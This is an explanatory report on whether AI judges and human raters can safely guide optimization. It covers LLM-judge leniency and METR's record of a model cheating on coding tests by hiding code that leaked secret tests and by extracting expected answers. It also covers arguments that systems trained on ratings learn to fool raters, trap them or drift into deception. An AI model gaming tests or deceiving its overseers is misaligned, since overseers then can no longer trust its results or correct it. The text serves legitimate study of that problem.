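Language models now do much of the scoring that reward models used to do, and the evidence on these judges concerns repeated use more than heavy tails. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) tested judges on systems that convert tables into structured text. Developers use the judge's scores to pick the best of several attempts, or add its criticisms to the prompt for another attempt. The judges gave weak guidance on both datasets tested, though they had looked adequate as evaluators. A judge can agree with people across many different outputs by telling good work from bad, but selection requires it to rank attempts at the same task that differ only slightly.

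*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* compares an LLM judge's scores with those of human experts on three real codebases. In one comparison, the judge gave 4 out of 5 and the expert gave 2. The judge also gave 4 to code that contained production passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as defensive. Three cases are too few to estimate how often such errors occur, but the paper points out that leniency towards a particular kind of flaw is a consistent bias, which optimization can exploit more easily than random noise.

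One possible defence is to make the judge solve the task before it reads the candidate's answer, so that it has its own answer for comparison. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) tested this under optimization. The candidate could no longer win by presenting its answer persuasively, but the optimizer moved towards whatever answer the judge had committed to. On a task that the judge couldn't solve, the defence made the results worse in both runs, and in one of them the final answers were exactly as good as the judge's own. The paper also cites an experiment by Zhou in which a judge's pass rate rose during training while true accuracy stayed flat.

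None of this evidence measures the tail of a judge's error, and no one seems to have published a fitted tail for a model judge. One reason may be the amount of work required. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error of a kind that affects 1 output in 10,000, a researcher needs reliable quality ratings for about 30,000 outputs, which would take experts 5,000 hours at ten minutes per rating.

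The experiments with a gold model don't fill this gap for human raters because, as Gao and colleagues say, their set-up leaves out the difference between what raters label as good and what people actually want. Wen and colleagues did measure human error, and found that people accepted wrong answers far more often after the model was trained. But they measured it only before and after training, so their experiment doesn't show how human error grows as selection gets stronger.

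### When the top score depends on the grading

Even where a computer checks the result, the highest scores can depend heavily on how people treat errors in the checking. An example comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The tests consist of over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

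METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

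| How METR treats detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Every row uses the same model and attempts, but the highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. In this report's terms, a successful cheat is an output with high approval and low quality. Most of the uncertainty comes from the hardest tasks. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several long tasks that are usually the most informative, so it must have flagged every attempt at them. An estimate for a model this capable depends mainly on those tasks.

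METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model could do honestly, because some of those attempts might have succeeded without cheating. It may also overstate the model's ability, because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems at software and research tasks.

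## The dispute over what this means for human oversight of AI

METR could discount GPT-5.6 Sol's results because its staff recognised the cheating. The dispute over human oversight is largely about whether overseers will still be able to recognise cheating when AI systems are more capable and their work is harder to check.

### Errors that a system can learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the pessimistic argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. His point 20 is that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that learns to predict ratings accurately will also learn which outputs fool the raters, and if it then maximizes the predicted rating, it will favour those outputs. Yudkowsky concludes that perfectly learning and perfectly maximizing human ratings kills the raters.

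This argument doesn't need a heavy tail. In the theorems about independent error, the error is a random draw, so a producer can't know in advance which outputs the evaluator will overrate. Yudkowsky has in mind an error that depends on the output in a way that a producer can learn, and the producer can then search for outputs that the evaluator overrates.

Collecting more ratings makes the remaining error more predictable. Suppose the error in a rating has two parts. One changes with the reader's mood and has a standard deviation of 10 points. The other is shared by all readers, such as a weakness for confident prose, and has a standard deviation of 5. In a single rating, the shared part makes up 20% of the error's variance. Averaging the ratings of 100 readers reduces the mood part's standard deviation to 1 point but leaves the shared part's at 5, so the shared part makes up 96% of the variance.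 The average is far more accurate than a single rating, but nearly all of its remaining error is the kind that a producer can learn.

Predictable errors are not lethal on their own. For example, a rater who always adds 3 points for neat formatting does little damage. Yudkowsky's argument that evaluator error leads to death relies on other points in the MIRI list. One is that an action can earn a high rating by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the raters, so a high rating does not establish that the action was good. Another is that people can't foresee the results of a plan that relies on facts they don't know. He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who would not understand from it why the air comes out cold. So he claims that some outputs get top approval despite having the lowest possible true quality, and that a strong enough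 search finds them. Point 20 concerns perfect maximization and gives no estimate of how much optimization short of that people could safely use.

### When a small error is harmless

In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), Eli Tyre asks the alignment researcher John Wentworth why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction would be lethal. Wentworth agrees that a slight error would be fine, but he thinks "bias" understates the problem, because in many situations people's ratings are very far from what they want. He says Goodhart's law is about generalization, not approximation, and an approximation that is accurate everywhere causes no trouble.

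A short derivation supports him. Suppose every rating is within B points of true quality. Let k be the top-rated proposal and m the best one. Then

V_k ≥ U_k − B ≥ U_m − B ≥ V_m − 2B

If no error exceeds 5 points, the top-rated proposal is within 10 points of the best, no matter how many proposals the funder collects. This holds even if the producer knows every error the reader makes. Wentworth adds that larger mistakes about bad options can be harmless. Overrating a terrible proposal by 50 points doesn't affect the choice if its rating is still low.

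The guarantee fails if the evaluator is badly wrong about any kind of output that the search can reach, including ordinary ones. Tyre recalls that at 20 he tried to maximize the number of pages he read per day, and drifted towards lighter books. Wentworth says that queues took up 95% of his time at a theme park but perhaps 30% of his memory of the day, so a rating given afterwards overstates how much he enjoyed it. He expects mild optimization of such ratings to leave people well off on paper but not very happy, a much less severe outcome than extinction.

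### Does training produce a system that pursues ratings?

Wentworth points out that Yudkowsky's point 20 describes what happens if a system optimizes hard for human ratings, but leaves open whether training on ratings produces such a system. Wentworth thinks it probably does. In his view, an AI system trained on ratings of happy and unhappy situations would form a concept of happiness much like ours, and also a concept of the process that produces the ratings. Whenever the two concepts would lead to different actions during training, following the rating process earns more reward, so training strengthens the tendency to follow it.

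In deployment, the system can pursue the same concept with far more power. Wentworth imagines it locking the raters into mechanical suits that press the approval button, or filling the ratings database with approvals. Tyre objects that developers would punish such behaviour in simulated tests. Wentworth replies that a system with an accurate model of its training would also model the people who rate the simulation. The real raters would penalise it for trapping simulated ones, but it would still get a good rating by trapping the real raters. The system could do this without a long-term plan or an intention to deceive.

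Tyre isn't fully persuaded. It seems to him that safe behaviour requires a moderate amount of generalization. The system has to get from "stabbing people is bad" and "shooting people is bad" to a general rule against harming people, but not so far that it learns a model of the rating process that overrides the rule. Wentworth answers, as a rough claim, that a system is general to the extent that it relies on modelling and search. Tyre isn't sure, because GPT-4 is fairly general and he guesses that it is closer to a collection of overlapping heuristics. He considers the argument a good guess about a kind of system that will probably surprise everyone.

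Tyre and Wentworth also discuss raters who know everything. Such raters would remove the pressure to prefer ratings over happiness, since the two would never differ in training, but the system could still generalize to either one afterwards. Tyre suggests that raters might only need to know whatever the AI system knows. Wentworth answers "maybe", because a system can also cause harm it has never considered, and training can favour strategies that fool raters without the system representing them as deception.

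In a comment on the dialogue, Thomas Kwa objected that hard selection on a flawed score can succeed, for instance when quality and error are independent and light-tailed. Another reader replied that writing the score as quality plus error wrongly suggests that the score always contains some quality, when a badly specified score might track quality in familiar cases and have nothing to do with it elsewhere. Kwa defended writing the score this way for cases where it leaves out something people value or includes something they don't, such as a way to trick the overseer.

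### Noisy labels and a human starting point

*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (Zack Davis, 2024) is a play in which an optimist, Simplicia, argues with a pessimist, Doomimir. Simplicia's best evidence is that neural networks tolerate very noisy training data. A network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than the most common wrong one. She asks why biased human ratings shouldn't likewise cause a small loss of performance instead of death.

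The network succeeds because the noise cancels out, as the reader's mood does in the earlier example. If the noisy labels are uniformly random across the ten digits, each image has on average three correct labels out of 21 and two of each wrong one, so the correct label is still the most common. But if most people labelled a certain kind of 1 as a 7, a network trained on their labels would learn to call it a 7.

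This reply claims that the evaluator's errors do not survive training, which is true of random errors but not of shared ones. It also concerns accuracy on typical inputs. A classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary digits can still be wrong about the one image a search finds when it looks for the most convincing 7. Simplicia herself grants that the argument about systematic error sounds plausible, and wonders whether both results might hold, but for different kinds of systems.

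Simplicia's other argument is stronger. Developers train language models mainly to predict human text, then adjust them with a comparatively small amount of training on ratings. She sees no sign that GPT-4 follows instructions as a means to some other end, and thinks it is generalizing from its training data in an intuitive way. Doomimir counters that being nice is not the best strategy for earning approval. Simplicia replies that this objection makes sense only if a reasoner with its own goals existed before training. Doomimir answers that training itself pushes the system towards goal-directed reasoning and towards modelling the process that rewards it. She allows that he could be right, but thinks this depends on how deep learning works and that philosophy alone can't justify his confidence.

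In the formal results, the human starting point corresponds to a good base distribution and stopping early limits selection, so the theorems about unlimited selection don't apply. But this protection lasts only while selection stays weak, which a KL penalty doesn't ensure if approval is heavy-tailed. A commenter on Jan Leike's work proposed going further and having models imitate existing alignment research, with no training on approval. This would avoid selecting for the evaluator's mistakes, but it would also give up the improvement that selection brings.

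### How large is the effect?

The optimizer's curse also applies to someone buying apples, where it does little harm. A critic can fairly ask the pessimists to show that the effect is large enough to matter, not merely that it exists. Suppose a shopper picks the best-looking of 20 apples, and looks and taste have a correlation of 0.7. The chosen apple will taste about 1.3 standard deviations better than average, compared with about 1.9 if the shopper could taste them all first. The curse lowers the result by a little over half a standard deviation, but choosing by looks is still much better than choosing at random.

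According to this reply, the search is not large and the errors are not extreme. Both claims are reasonable for apples, because the shop has few of them, their taste varies within limits, and they aren't adapting to the shopper. But if growers learned that people pay for colour and bred for it at the expense of taste, all the apples would taste worse, and choosing more carefully would not help much. A capable AI system trained on approval is in the growers' position, because it can adapt its output to what evaluators approve.

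It is fair to ask for numbers, but neither side can provide them, because no one has measured the tail of human rating error. Selection was usually harmless in the audit by Gui and colleagues, but Maier and colleagues would still limit optimization in advance. Until the measurements exist, the right choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Waiting for evidence is sensible for a shop assistant that recommends apples, but the case for limiting optimization in advance is much stronger for a system whose errors might be irreversible.

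### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of the practical disagreement concerns a plan to have AI systems do alignment research and have people check it. Thomas and Kwa, in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, think the plan works if evaluating proposals is substantially easier than generating them. They say Wentworth disagrees on this point with Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, and Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI in 2022. In their model, much of alignment consists of finding an evaluator that has light-tailed errors, can judge very complicated plans and isn't itself dangerous. They expect ambitious plans to vary more in value and be harder to judge, so the proposals with the most at stake would tend to be the hardest to check.

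Leike argued in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) that developers need only a system good enough to help them find better alignment techniques, not a solution for all future systems. Later that year, in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, he gave as one reason for his optimism that evaluation is easier than generation, in alignment research as in many other fields. In the discussion of the earlier essay, Wentworth objected that searching for proposals that look promising to a reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer.

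Christiano answered that the size of this problem depends on the field. He said that recognising a good idea is much easier than having one in mathematics, physics and computer science, and he put alignment somewhere in the middle. Wentworth thought this was easy to explain, because those fields have precise formulations of what they study and alignment doesn't yet have them. Christiano replied that recognising a good formulation is also easier than inventing one.

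Wentworth then argued that, among all ten-page documents, alignment proposals that look good and are good should be exponentially rarer than those that only look good, because they must satisfy a second complicated condition. Another participant illustrated this with made-up numbers, assuming 2^100 correct proposals among documents of 10,000 bits. The table adds that participant's guesses about how many documents would still persuade Christiano after reviews of different lengths. The last column is calculated from these numbers by division.

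| Length of review | Persuasive documents | Share of these that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| One rating during training | 2^300 | 1 in 10^60 |
| A day | 2^250 | 1 in 10^45 |
| A month | 2^200 | 1 in 10^30 |
| Five years | 2^150 | 1 in 10^15 |

Christiano objected that the same argument would apply to human researchers, yet not all of their persuasive proposals are worthless. He added that its conclusion would barely change with the reviewer's skill until the reviewer was almost perfect. He found it more useful to think about delegating work to sociopathic humans. Wentworth replied that people can inspect their own thinking and so trust the process as well as the result, whereas an AI system could more easily fake a human-looking train of thought than follow one. They agreed that they disagreed on this point and did not pursue it further.

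Christiano seems right to object to the counting argument, which gives every persuasive document the same weight, because no author, human or machine, writes that way. The distribution of what authors actually write and the reviewer's error rates matter more. Suppose 1% of a system's proposals are good, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. About 48% of the accepted proposals are then good. If the system learns to write bad proposals that the reviewer accepts half the time, the share falls to 1.8%, with no change in the reviewer's skill or in the number of good proposals. Wentworth's worry still applies in that form, but it depends on how easily a system can learn to fool the reviewer.

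Christiano thinks that whether fooling the reviewer is easier than doing good work depends on the length of the review. In a short review, he thinks fooling the reviewer is plainly easier. In a long one, with equally well-informed critics pointing out flaws, he expects honest work to become easier quickly, depending on the kind of work. In terms of the earlier model of a producer dividing its time, he is claiming that critics reduce the return on exploitation below the return on one more hour of honest work. The debate experiment by Carro and colleagues offers modest support, since opposing AI debaters made human judges more accurate, though the judges were still often wrong.

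### What "easier" has to mean

Leike distinguishes two versions of the claim. In the strong version, people can tell good proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. Rejecting good proposals matters less, because a reviewer who rejects 99% of them needs only 100 times as many drafts. RLHF would be enough for a first useful system if the strong version were true, but Leike thinks it is unlikely to be true. In the weak version, people with AI assistance can evaluate proposals better than they can write them. He is generally optimistic that this would be enough to supervise superhuman alignment research.

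The weak version doesn't imply the condition the theorems require. It compares the difficulty of two tasks, but safe selection depends on how often the reviewer makes very large mistakes and on which proposals. A reviewer might judge 999 of 1,000 proposals correctly, far more than they could write, and still approve the worst one when a system searches for it. To support Leike's conclusion, AI assistance has to catch the errors that the search would otherwise find.

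In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth traces the intuition that checking is easier than generating to a special class of problems. Computer scientists define the class NP, roughly, as the problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it isn't evidence that solutions to other problems are easy to check. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it halts. An overseer doesn't need to judge every program, and can send back one that is too hard to check and ask for a simpler one. This works when the difficulty is visible, but it doesn't help against a program that looks simple and contains a hidden trick, and a producer trained on approval learns to write the programs that don't get sent back.

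Encryption is another counterexample, since scrambling a message is easier than breaking the code. When it came up at Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he answered that what matters is whether checking is easier than doing for the tasks people care about, and he claimed that it is for academic research, including alignment research. Joe Carlsmith instead emphasises in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* (2025) that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others.

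Participants in the 2022 discussion also disagreed about cryptography. One argued that people are too easily convinced by informal arguments, and that researchers spent far more effort learning what makes a cipher secure than designing AES, a standard cipher that still has no proof of security. Christiano thought there was basically no question that recognising a good cipher is easier than designing one, and that the same holds for attacks. Both can be right, because a reviewer can confirm that an attack works once a critic has found it, but has only indirect evidence that a cipher is safe if the critic finds nothing. AI critics will therefore help most with flaws that someone can demonstrate.

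If people can't evaluate alignment proposals at all, they can't tell which human-written ones to implement either. Participants in the same discussion noted, however, that although honest researchers make mistakes, nobody has selected their proposals for looking safe while being unsafe. Reviewers of human work rely on the author's good faith without noticing it. Christiano concluded from the difficulty of recognising progress that human researchers should keep doing alignment research themselves, partly because it teaches them what to look for when they supervise machines.

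### Noticing failures and revising the score

Leike's optimism also rests on developers being able to iterate, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Davis's Simplicia gives the example of a video game agent that had learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level and kept running right when the coin was somewhere else. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to teach the intended behaviour. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted that failure, since she would have to with a powerful enough system.

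Most of the theorems assume that the score stays fixed, but developers who iterate can change it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model shows that updating the objective can keep improvements real if the overseer knows what is missing from it and the system changes things slowly. A capable system can keep the overseer from knowing what is missing. Suppose 1,000 of a system's 100,000 answers misrepresent something, and raters catch 900 of these and approve the other 100. The developers then train until the kinds they caught are gone. The observed failure rate falls from 0.9% to zero, but the 100 that raters missed remain, and training has been rewarding them. Tyre describes the same process in his dialogue with Wentworth, and expects it to turn accidental misrepresentation into increasingly sophisticated deception.

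Iteration therefore works only as well as the overseers' independent evidence allows. A bridge collapse reveals a design error even if reviewers approved the drawings. Research on present-day AI systems often has such checks because someone can run the code. These checks are weakest for the question Yudkowsky cares about most, which is whether a system much more capable than its overseers would behave well when they could no longer stop it.

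Part of the optimists' case depends on timing. One participant in the 2022 discussion expected AI systems to do useful alignment work for 5 to 10 years or more before they began to deceive their overseers. METR found hidden code in GPT-5.6 Sol's submissions, which is evidence that concealed exploitation came sooner. But cheating on a test is much narrower than pretending to be aligned, and METR did detect it.

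### Outputs that people can check almost without error

Human oversight is strongest for formal proofs. A small program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so the error in judging whether a theorem follows from its assumptions is close to zero for every possible proof. This meets Wentworth's requirement that evaluation be accurate everywhere, even against a capable producer, which could gain an advantage only by exploiting a bug in the checker. Thomas and Kwa mention proofs as a case in which very good plans may be easier to evaluate than ordinary ones.

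The difficulty is then in the statement of the theorem, because someone still has to judge, by informal argument, whether its formal definitions capture what people mean by a safe system. If the AI system writes both the theorem and the proof, it can search for a statement that sounds reassuring but guarantees little. If people write the statement and the system supplies only the proof, the system has far less opportunity to exploit their judgement, but they have to know how to state what they want.
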